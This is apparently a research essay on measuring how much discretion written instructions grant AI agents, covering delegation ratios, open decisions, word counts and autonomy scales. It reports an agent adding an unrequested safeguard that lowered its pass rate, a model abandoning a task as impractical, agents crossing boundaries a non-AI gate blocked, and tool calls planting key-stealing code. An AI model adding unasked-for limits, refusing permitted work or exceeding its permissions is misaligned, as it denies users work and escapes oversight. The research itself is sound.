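Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word file of explicit rules with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests without using an AI model. In 90 steps behind the gate, programming agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service seven times. Because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the rules file on these boundaries without the gate, so the experiment shows that the gate worked but not whether the file would have worked alone.

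Written rules can also restrict an agent more than the principal intended. In one study, when OpenAI's Codex CLI was given a rules file, it added a safeguard that the file called for but the tasks did not, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

A coder should therefore publish the stated and enforced scores side by side. Combining them by discounting every written limit by 19.2 percent would be a mistake, since compliance varies with the model, the software and the situation. If the two scores are far apart, the principal is relying heavily on the model to comply.

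## Measuring the discretion left by gaps in instructions

A user who tells an AI agent "handle my inbox" has written one provision. The delegation ratio is 1.00 if the coder decides that this provision delegates, and 0 if the coder treats it as a duty with some open details. If the coder chooses 1.00 and the user then adds nine fixed rules about which newsletters to archive, the ratio falls to 0.10. But the agent still decides which messages to answer, what to promise in the replies and which invitations to accept. Most of its discretion comes from matters the user never mentioned, which a count of provisions leaves out.

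A coder can measure these gaps by starting from the decisions the task requires, the readings of the text that people accept, or the agent's behavior. Researchers have used versions of all three methods to test AI models, but using them to score how much discretion a principal grants is still a proposal.

### Four sources of open choice

**Explicit permission.** The refund agent may decide what counts as enough evidence of a fault. The delegation ratio already counts such provisions, however broad they are. A prompt in *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle incomplete client requirements, tells the agent to choose "a reasonable implementation" for every detail the materials don't specify.

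**Vague words** leave discretion even when the instructions cover a case. The refund agent may waive the 30-day limit in "deserving cases", but both granting and refusing a late claim may fit that wording.

**Missing cases.** The refund agent's instructions don't specify whether to pay before the customer has returned the item. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, which they define as leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible.

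The agent's rules can conflict. It must refund delivery in full if the shop sent the wrong item, but it may not refund sale items. Both rules apply to a customer who bought a lamp in the sale and received the wrong one.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* has a procedure that helps tell these apart. For each pair of possible chatbot responses, it records which response each written principle favors. If at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other, the principles settle the matter. If they favor different responses, they conflict, and if none favors either, they are silent. The paper applied 21 principles to two sets of paired responses and found conflicts in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. A coder could do the same for each decision the refund agent faces by listing the provisions that favor each option. If a provision is vague, the coder would not be able to assign it confidently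 to either option.

The paper also warns that adding principles can fill gaps in the instructions but create conflicts between principles. A principal who keeps adding rules may therefore leave the agent with as many open choices as before.

### Listing the decisions a task requires

The most direct method is to list the decisions a task requires and mark which ones the instructions settle. The table does this for a refund claim, using the same instructions that produced the refund agent's index of 0.257.

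| | Decision | What the text provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to look up the order first | Always, before replying | Settled |
| 2 | Which goods to exclude | Gift cards, sale items, personalized goods | Settled |
| 3 | Who approves the refund | The manager, above $200 | Settled |
| 4 | Where to send the money | The card the customer used | Settled |
| 5 | Who handles a foreign-language message | The translation agent | Settled |
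| 6 | Who answers a threat to sue | The manager, from the agent's draft | Settled |
| 7 | What to tell a customer whose claim fails | How to appeal | Settled |
| 8 | What evidence proves a fault | The agent decides | Open: explicit permission |
| 9 | Whether to accept a late claim | Only in "deserving cases" | Open: vague words |
| 10 | Whether to pay before the item comes back | Nothing | Open: missing case |
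| 11 | Whether minor damage earns a full or partial refund | Nothing | Open: missing case |
| 12 | Whether to refund delivery if the wrong item replaced a sale item | One rule for, one against | Open: conflicting rules |

The text leaves 5 of the 12 decisions open, a share of 0.42. The index is lower mainly because it includes a discount for constraints. The delegation ratio was 0.40 before that discount, and applying the same discount to 0.42 would give 0.27.

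The two measures are close only by coincidence. Just two of the five open decisions, those about evidence and late claims, come from provisions that the index counts as delegating. The index also counts six other provisions as delegating, but most of them concern other parts of the agent's job, such as disputing chargebacks.

The measures also respond differently to new rules. If the shop added a rule to refund 20 percent of the price for minor damage, the open share would fall from 0.42 to 0.33, but the index would fall only to 0.245. If the shop instead added ten fixed rules about spelling and greetings, with no new type of constraint, the index would fall to 0.171 and the open share would stay the same. In both cases, the open share seems to reflect the agent's actual discretion more accurately.

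The weakness of this method is that the score depends on which decisions the coder lists. A coder who added the choice of courier would find 6 of 13 decisions open, or 0.46. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They used an AI model to extract requirements from existing prompts, suggest ways the task could go wrong, and look for mistakes in the output of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and the final list included those marked by at least one of them. For the refund agent, a coder could use other shops' return policies, past complaints and the advice of experienced clerks. The coder should finish the list before reading the grant, because otherwise it will tend to contain the decisions the principal remembered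 to mention.

Researchers could check whether coders find gaps by creating some on purpose. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming requests and makes them vague or incomplete by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing precise words with vague ones. If coders received a grant altered in this way, the share of planted gaps they found would show how far to trust their lists of gaps.

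Before marking a decision as open, a coder also has to check the text that the agent sends to its model along with the user's prompt. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined five programming agents and found that a 21-character test prompt made up less than 0.1 percent of the text each agent sent. The full text ranged from about 29,000 characters in OpenCode to about 125,000 in Qwen Code. Some of that text may settle decisions that the user left open, and the coder should mark those decisions separately as the vendor's. The coder can't rely on message labels to tell who wrote what, because Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labeled as the user's.

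Counting every open decision equally is another simplification, and gaps about the target of an action seem especially important. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, each written in 32 versions. The correct action stayed the same, but the versions differed in how clearly they stated it, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers ran all 2,208 prompts with five combinations of model and framework (the software that connects a model to its tools), and no human approved the actions.

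When agents acted, they did exactly the right thing in 67.9 percent of runs if the request named a unique target, but in 8.6 percent if it used the vaguest description. Unclear wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 50.9 to 29.4 percent, and the potential for damage had almost no effect. Two of the three models were small, so stronger models may guess better. Still, a coder should flag any open decision about which file, account or order the agent will act on.

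### Collecting the readings that people accept

Another method is to give several readers the same text and the same case and compare their answers. He and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of how evenly answers spread:

disagreement = − sum over answers of (share of readers × log₂ of that share)

If five readers all agree that the refund agent should refund delivery on the sale lamp, the result is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

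Because a clear instruction can still delegate a lot, it is better to measure discretion by asking readers which actions they would accept. Suppose five readers judge how much store credit an agent may give a customer whose parcel came a week late. All five might accept $10 or $30, three might accept $100, and none might accept $1,000. The amounts that all five accept show the discretion the principal clearly granted, while the disagreement over $100 shows where its limit is uncertain.

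Some disagreement is about whether a rule applies at all. He and colleagues had an AI model reword rules to reduce disagreement about how to read them. One rule originally required a chatbot's responses to oppose torture and cruelty. The new version only forbade responses that promoted or condoned them, and average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the rewording saw no substantial change in meaning. But the test used ordinary conversations, few of which can have involved torture. Much of the original disagreement was probably about whether a response on an unrelated subject broke the rule by failing to oppose torture. A coder can learn little from such disagreement about how much discretion the rule leaves.

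A panel of similar readers would make a text look more definite than it is. In He and colleagues' tests, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though the tendency varied from rule to rule. Telling the models to follow the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement.

Human readers may also answer from their own preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* compared human annotators' choices in two datasets with a set of 21 principles. In cases where the principles agreed, annotators had picked the response the principles opposed 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. The paper calls such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the researchers had borrowed the principles from a different project and the annotators had not used them. For a discretion score, readers need to see the grant and be told to answer from it.

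The same study shows why the model being measured should not also decide which response each principle favors. GPT-4o did both, and it went against the principles in less than 1 percent of such cases.

### Running the AI agent repeatedly

The third method is to give an agent the same request many times and see how much the outcomes vary. It requires no list of decisions or panel of readers, and it can reveal choices that nobody thought of. But it has the most serious flaw of the three methods, because it measures the agent's behavior along with the principal's text.

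Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of data in *AM-Bench*. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks that had complete instructions, making the goal, the context or the limits either ambiguous or missing. One task was to count the lines in a file. In one incomplete version, the agents were asked for a suitable summary instead, and in another they were given the file's name but not told what to produce. Five models in four frameworks attempted all seven versions of each task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents could ask questions but received no answers. The table gives the percentage of runs that finished the task, respected the intended limits, or did both.

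| Version of the request | Finished | Respected limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Limits missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the request left out the limits, every run that finished the task broke them. The agents were not disobeying, since nobody had told them about the limits. But because nearly all of them handled the omission in the same way, a researcher who looked only for variation might wrongly conclude that the request had left nothing open.

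Training can produce this kind of uniformity. Yang and colleagues gave models prompts containing only half of the 20 requirements for a task and checked whether the output met the others. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. Those matters would look settled across repeated runs, although the principal had not mentioned them. The defaults also changed when vendors updated their models, even though the principal had granted the same discretion before and after. For example, GPT-4o's responses became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim between its May and August 2024 versions.

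The framework also affects how much results vary between runs. In AM-Bench, an agent running in Codex succeeded at least once in three tries on 36.1 percent of the incomplete requests but all three times on only 9.7 percent, so its results were mixed on 26.4 percent. With the same models and requests in the NullClaw framework, results were mixed on 16.0 percent. Some of this variation is ordinary failure, since agents failed almost a quarter of the time even with complete instructions. Anyone using repeated runs should also run a complete version of the request, to see how much more the outcomes vary when instructions are missing.

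Using several models helps to separate defaults from settled decisions. Suppose a coder runs the refund agent ten times on each of three models to see whether it pays before the item comes back. Two models pay first every time and the third always waits. Each model has an entropy of 0, so any one of them would suggest that the instructions settle the question. Across all 30 runs, the split is 20 to 10, which gives an entropy of 0.92. The useful quantity is the difference:

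effect of defaults = entropy of all runs together − average entropy within each model

Here the difference is 0.92 − 0, so all of the spread is between models. A large difference is good evidence that the text left a decision open and that each model's training settled it. A small difference is harder to interpret, because different vendors' models may share a default.

A clarifying question during a run is evidence that the agent found a gap, but counting questions is a poor way to measure the gaps. On Ji and colleagues' prompts, the rate of asking ranged from 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode to 44.5 percent for Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which all ten models asked too little and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have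 raised the share of runs that respected limits missing from the instructions only from 4.7 to 9.4 percent.

Asking the model directly works better. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered without asking for clarification when only given the question. A coder could therefore ask a model to list the decisions that a grant leaves open, then check the list by hand. The assumptions that agents state as they work also point to open decisions that the coder may have missed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

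### Do shared norms fill most of the gaps?

An experienced shop clerk could find far fewer than five open decisions in the refund agent's instructions, because clerks know how shops usually treat customers. If this kind of knowledge settles most gaps, the open share overstates discretion.

The law on people who act for others gives this objection some support. Kolt explains that it requires a delegate to infer reasonably what the principal wants from the principal's words, conduct and situation, and sometimes to ask. Kolt concludes that a delegate's authority is less a fixed mandate than a continuing process of interpretation. If so, a score based only on the text of the instructions would be incomplete.

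But shared norms settle only one of the five open decisions with any confidence. If the shop sent the wrong lamp, almost any clerk would refund the delivery charge, whether or not the lamp was in the sale. Norms narrow the decision about late claims, since a customer who was in the hospital deserves a waiver and one who just forgot probably doesn't, but many cases fall in between. Shops differ on whether to pay before an item comes back and on what to do about minor damage. No norm can settle what counts as evidence, because the shop has told the agent to decide. That leaves 4 of 12 decisions open, or 0.33. A coder could test these guesses by asking ten experienced clerks and treating a decision as settled if at least nine give the same answer.

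Studies of AI models also suggest that norms fill some gaps but not most. The 41.1 percent in Yang and colleagues' study is a rough estimate of how often models supply what a principal left out. It comes from three models from 2024 and early 2025, the newest of which did somewhat better. The rate was 70.7 percent for requirements about format but only 22.9 percent for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travelers about the weather. Many decisions about money and permission are conditional in the same way. Norms also help little with particular facts. An agent can't infer from general custom which of three old branches the user wants to delete, which may be why vague targets caused so much trouble in Ji and colleagues' tests.

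Kolt's account also supports counting some gaps as real delegation, because a principal may leave an instruction ambiguous on purpose, for much the same reasons that legislators delegate. The delegate still makes the choice, although a norm of reasonable interpretation guides how. Leaving things out can also make practical sense. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 percent when a prompt contained 19 requirements.

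It is also unclear how far the legal norms apply to software. Desai and Riedl argue that the law identifies the problems to look for but that applying it directly to AI agents is not the best way to manage them. A study should therefore report two figures for the refund agent's open share, 0.42 from the text alone and 0.33 after allowing for shared norms. The coder would have to ask the owner to find out whether the shop left the remaining four decisions open on purpose.

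## Using instruction length as a proxy

A computer can count the words in a grant much faster than a trained reader can code it. Political scientists have tried using word counts to measure discretion in statutes. Huber and Shipan (2002) compare laws on a single issue in *The Design of Laws across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?*. They assume that the more words a legislature writes on that issue, the less it leaves the agency to decide.

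### The argument and its tests

A short law leaves an agency to fill in the details, while a long law on the same program might specify who qualifies, who may provide the service and how the state pays providers. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, longer statutes mostly describe what the policy should be and say less about the procedures for carrying it out. A word count may therefore reflect limits on the content of decisions, which Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen categories mostly miss.

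Huber and Shipan expect legislators to write more detailed laws when they disagree with the agency. But writing detailed laws takes time and skill, so the legislature also needs the capacity to do it. Legislators who can control the agency in other ways, such as by vetoing its rules, need less detail.

To test this, Huber and Shipan needed many legislatures writing laws on the same subject at the same time. They used Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, because its costs and enrollment rose sharply in every state in the early 1990s. In Michigan, the number of people eligible grew by nearly 25 percent between 1990 and 1994. Huber and Shipan collected all the laws affecting Medicaid recipients that the states enacted in 1995 and 1996. The amount of policy detail in these laws depended on whether different parties controlled the governorship and the legislature, whether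 different parties controlled the legislature's two chambers, how professional the legislature was, and whether it had a legislative veto. In *Deciding to Delegate*, Bitzer studied welfare laws in 16 states from 1998 to 2000 and also found that more professional legislatures left agencies less discretion.

*The Design of Laws across Parliamentary Systems* covers 19 parliamentary democracies. No single program had forced all of these countries to legislate at once, so Huber and Shipan needed another way to hold the issue fixed. According to Wikisum, they used labor laws, and their main results held again, with less discretion where conflict or legislative capacity was greater.

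*Legislatures, Courts, and Statutory Control of the Bureaucracy across the U.S. States* (McGrath, 2013) used the number of words added to each state's Medicaid laws in the same two years to study the role of courts. Legislatures wrote the longest laws when courts were moderately likely to step in on their side. A likely explanation is that legislatures don't need detail if the courts will help anyway, and gain nothing from it if the courts never will. Length therefore depends partly on what other controls the principal has. For example, a user who approves every action of an AI agent can give it short instructions without granting it much discretion.

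### Do longer statutes bind the people who apply them?

Randazzo, Waterman and Fix (2011), in *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint*, examined how state supreme court judges voted from 1995 to 1998 in criminal and civil liberties cases that involved a state statute. They expected more detailed statutes to hold back liberal judges and help conservative ones, because statutes in these areas usually extend the state's authority over individuals.

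The 29,429 votes in criminal cases fit that expectation. Between the shortest statutes and the longest, the probability that a liberal judge would cast a liberal vote fell from about 0.45 to 0.35, while the probability that a conservative judge would cast a conservative vote rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. The 910 votes in civil liberties cases showed the same pattern. So detail mainly constrains delegates who would have preferred to act differently.

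The effect is small for such a wide range of lengths. Randazzo and colleagues used the logarithm of the word count because they reasoned that another 1,000 words matter more in a short law than in a long one. Their scale runs from about 170 words to about 226,000, which is roughly ten doublings, so each doubling changed the probability by about one percentage point.

The word counts are also doubtful. One example, the Texas statute on aggravated sexual assault, has 166,493 words and cites many court decisions. Legislatures rarely write case citations into the definition of a crime, but legal databases add them as notes. Randazzo and colleagues took their texts from such a database, so the counts probably include the notes. If so, length partly measures how often courts had already interpreted a statute, and those earlier rulings may have constrained the judges more than the legislature's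 wording did.

### What length misses

Bolton and Thrower object that length can measure only constraint, while a longer law may also delegate more authority. Their data on federal spending from 1980 to 2013 support this. When Congress gave an agency 1 percent more money, the committee report instructing the agency tended to be about 0.4 percent longer. At that rate, an agency with twice the budget would have a report about a third longer, and would appear to have less discretion if judged by page count alone. Bolton and Thrower instead divide the money by the number of pages, and on that measure the agency's discretion rises by about half. A similar ratio might work for AI agents that spend money, but not for those that only edit files.

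A short text can also be strict. *Leximetrics* (2002), a draft study that counted words in the laws of different countries, gives the example of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which takes one short sentence to state.

Drafting habits are another source of error. Page's *Law and the Construction of Policy* analyzes 1,150 laws that five countries passed in 2014. Swedish statutes often contain only broad directions, because Swedish courts also consult the reports and debates behind a law. In France, officials can make regulations without express permission in a statute. Page argues that missing detail may therefore reflect convention, and in some countries may not give anyone discretion. Similarly, some projects keep their rules in a separate style guide and leave the AI agent's configuration file nearly empty.

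Holding the topic fixed, as Huber and Shipan did, answers some of these objections. It avoids comparing a long tax law with a short law on national parks, whose lengths differ for many reasons besides discretion. Comparing states within one country should also reduce differences in drafting habits. But a Medicaid law that gives the agency a new power to set fees will still be longer than one that doesn't, even though it grants more discretion.

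### Adding words to an AI agent's instructions

The same problem is easy to reproduce with the refund agent. Each of the longer versions below adds 11 words to one instruction.

| Version | Instruction | Words | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged. | 6 | – |
| Limits added | Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged, up to $50, if they send a photo within 14 days. | 17 | Narrower |
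| Background added | Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged. We have sold lamps since 1988 and ship them from Leeds. | 17 | Unchanged |
| Example added | Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged. For example, refund someone whose lamp arrives with a broken shade. | 17 | Unchanged |
| Power added | Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged, or offer a replacement, a discount or whatever else seems fair. | 17 | Wider |

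A word count would treat the four longer versions as equally restrictive. The example leaves discretion unchanged only because nobody would doubt that a broken shade is damage. An example about a scratched base would narrow the agent's discretion a little by settling whether cosmetic damage counts.

In real instructions, constraints may make up only a small part of the text. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real applications of AI agents. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, or roughly 145 words per constraint. Configuration files also contain a lot of description.

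Length is also a weaker proxy for discretion when an AI agent writes the text. Huber and Shipan's theory assumes that detail takes effort to write, so legislators include it when they care about the result. Programming agents can now produce a configuration file on command. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that 95 to 100 percent of the files written by each of three models contained a project overview, compared with 36 percent for a fourth model. A user who accepts such a file adds hundreds of words without necessarily having decided to limit the agent.

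### Do AI agents follow long instructions?

If a model stops following some rules as more are added, a long text will constrain it less than one would expect from the word count. The principal has not granted more discretion, but the gap between stated and actual limits grows.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included only 68 percent of them.

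That limit is now out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the test harder. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words even at 5,000, though it dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Some failures were refusals, as when GPT-5.5 stopped partway and explained that the report was impractical. Including a word is an easy rule to follow, though, and Arize acknowledges that its results don't prove models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

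Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found much lower limits. He mixed required and forbidden words with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, and counted only answers that followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 24 percent with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules. Formatting the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made little difference for most models.

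The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a model follows each of 500 rules 99 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will produce a flawless answer less than 1 percent of the time. The share of rules an AI agent follows is usually the better guide to how far the text constrains it, but a single failure can matter more if the broken rule protects something important.

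Rules also differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas but met a required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time, even when each was the only rule. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tries to create a standard unit of load by using only rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov hopes to use such figures to express the load of any prompt in this unit, which would be more informative than a word count. Nobody has yet shown that the conversion works for ordinary instructions.

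### What configuration files change

Gloaguen and colleagues tested programming agents with and without configuration files on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files written by AI models lowered it slightly, also within the range of chance, and raised costs by 20 percent or more. File length had no significant effect on success.

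*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, though it could not rule out effects smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed mostly because they implemented the change badly, and a configuration file could not have supplied the missing skill.

The files can still constrain agents. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of that difference is probably due to the projects, since developers mention uv where they already use it. But agents also used such tools more when the researchers supplied the file than when they removed it. An instruction to use uv takes away a choice whether or not the agent completes the task, so success rates are a poor test of whether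 longer instructions leave less discretion.

### When a word count is usable

A word count is most defensible when comparing many grants for the same job. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same refund agent with the same tools, permissions and spending limits, and each shop writes its own rules. The shops with longer rules have probably left the agent less to decide. Comparing word counts would reveal very little if one agent handled refunds and the other wrote code, or if only one of two refund agents could issue store credit.

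As with the delegation ratio, the count should leave out background, duplicates and the vendor's text. A researcher should analyze files written by AI models separately, and should also separate texts by language, because the same rule can take more words in one language than in another. Taking the logarithm of the count is sensible, since adding 100 words to a 100-word text probably removes more choices than adding 100 words to a 2,000-word text.

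Before relying on the count, the researcher should code a random sample by hand, perhaps 50 of the 1,000 grants, and check that longer texts leave fewer decisions open. The share of open decisions is a better measure for this check than the variation measure of constraint, which tends to rise with length anyway. The sample would also show how often the added words grant new powers. If they often do, the researcher should count those provisions separately or drop the proxy for that job.

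## Comparing the index with autonomy levels

The main alternative to the discretion index, which starts from the text of a grant, is to place an AI agent on a scale of autonomy levels, usually according to how much a human takes part in the work. These scales are much more common than indices in writing about AI agents, and they are easier to use.

### Where the levels come from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and ranked automation in ten levels. In the version given by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer does the following at each level:

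1. It gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

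From level 5 upward, the levels differ only in when the human can object and what the human finds out, not in the size of the decision.

The best-known scale of autonomy levels comes from the engineering standards body SAE. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels for road vehicles: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task. At level 3 a human must be ready to take over, at level 4 the system provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere. The levels work well for comparing cars because every car has the same job, but AI agents' jobs vary so much that two agents at the same level may have been given very different things to decide.

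### The five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an AI agent to operate without its user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the AI agent does | What the user can do | Example in June 2025 |
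|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; leaves planning and matters of preference to the user | Start or approve every action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit its work or take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback and request changes, but not necessarily take over | Gemini Deep Research |
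| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approve or reject, and choose beforehand what needs approval | Devin, a programming agent |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels to show that the levels don't depend on capability. Its user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when asked. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent does the research but asks which areas to explore more deeply. At level 4, it chooses the datasets itself and stops only when it needs something like a password or approval of its proposed format. At level 5, it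 delivers a finished report.

The discretion index would barely distinguish the top three versions. If a coder treats the request as one delegating provision and any duty to check with the user as a condition on it, the index is 1 × (1 − 1/14), or 0.93, at both level 3, where the agent must consult the user, and level 4, where it needs approval. At level 5, the index is 1.00.

Feng and colleagues also propose testing an agent to find its level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the required rate. The amount of help it needs determines its level. This fits poorly with their definition, because a weaker model or harder tasks would increase the help an agent needs, and so lower its level, even if its design stayed the same.

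### Revisions and rival ladders in 2026

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five roles but add a second scale for what the agent can reach and change:

1. only the text it receives
2. safe local tools
3. outside sources that it can read
4. outside records that it can change and easily restore
5. changes that are costly to undo, such as payments

An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can therefore score high on the first scale and low on the second. An agent that updates official records, but only when an official triggers each step, scores low on the first and high on the second.

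One of their examples doesn't fit a single level. A public body uses AI agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. When the software's confidence is high, it sends the document without review (level 5). Otherwise, a human expert checks the document first (level 4). The share of documents at each level would describe this system better than either level alone.

Safin and Balta also changed level 5. In the original, the observer can only switch the agent off, while in their version the human can intervene. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. A user who watches and redirects the agent without approving anything fits the revised level 5 but none of the original levels very well. A study that switched versions partway through could therefore report more fully autonomous agents even if users'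 habits had not changed.

Other autonomy scales use the same numbers and words differently, so "level 4" means little unless a study names its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and measures, includes an earlier scale by Morris and co-authors that ranks the AI's role. At level 2 of that scale, the AI is a "consultant" that gives substantial help when a human calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels A0 to A4. A2 requires human approval for each consequential action, A3 allows action within set bounds, and A4 also lets the agent pass bounded authority to others.

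### Scoring the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored AI agents by reading the code that runs them. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and rated each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Much of the evidence comes from a few settings, such as one that controls whether the agent consults a human always, only about when to end, or never. The table shows the two ends of each scale, the number of applications rated higher, and how closely three raters agreed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

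| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults | Never consults | 7 | 0.65 |
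| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The method avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. It also showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings. But agreement was lowest on actions, the attribute closest to what a permission count measures, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

The ratings for human involvement also have problems. Cihon and colleagues report that two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each include one component that consults a human and others that don't. Their published rules put mixed settings in the middle, yet they rated Dream Team higher and GraphRAG lower. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and they suggest that the answer may depend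 on the actions. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact.

### Rating single actions from 1 to 10

Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an AI agent) from customers who build on its models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and from 1 to 10 for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

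| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

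Some of these actions were probably simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place, and believes that many of the apparent thefts were safety tests.

Trading cryptocurrency and sending meeting reminders have almost the same autonomy score. An agent trading for profit probably has far more to decide than one sending reminders, so the score seems to depend heavily on whether a human was directing the agent at the time. This is a guess based on the descriptions, since the underlying instructions are private.

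Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and describes the scores as comparative indicators. Claude saw each call with its instructions and the earlier conversation, but not the rest of the agent's work. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files 200 times counts for far more than one that finishes in two steps.

### How the measures compare

| | User-role levels | Code inspection | 1 to 10 rating | Discretion index |
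|---|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | A product or a particular use of it | An application | One tool call | One grant |
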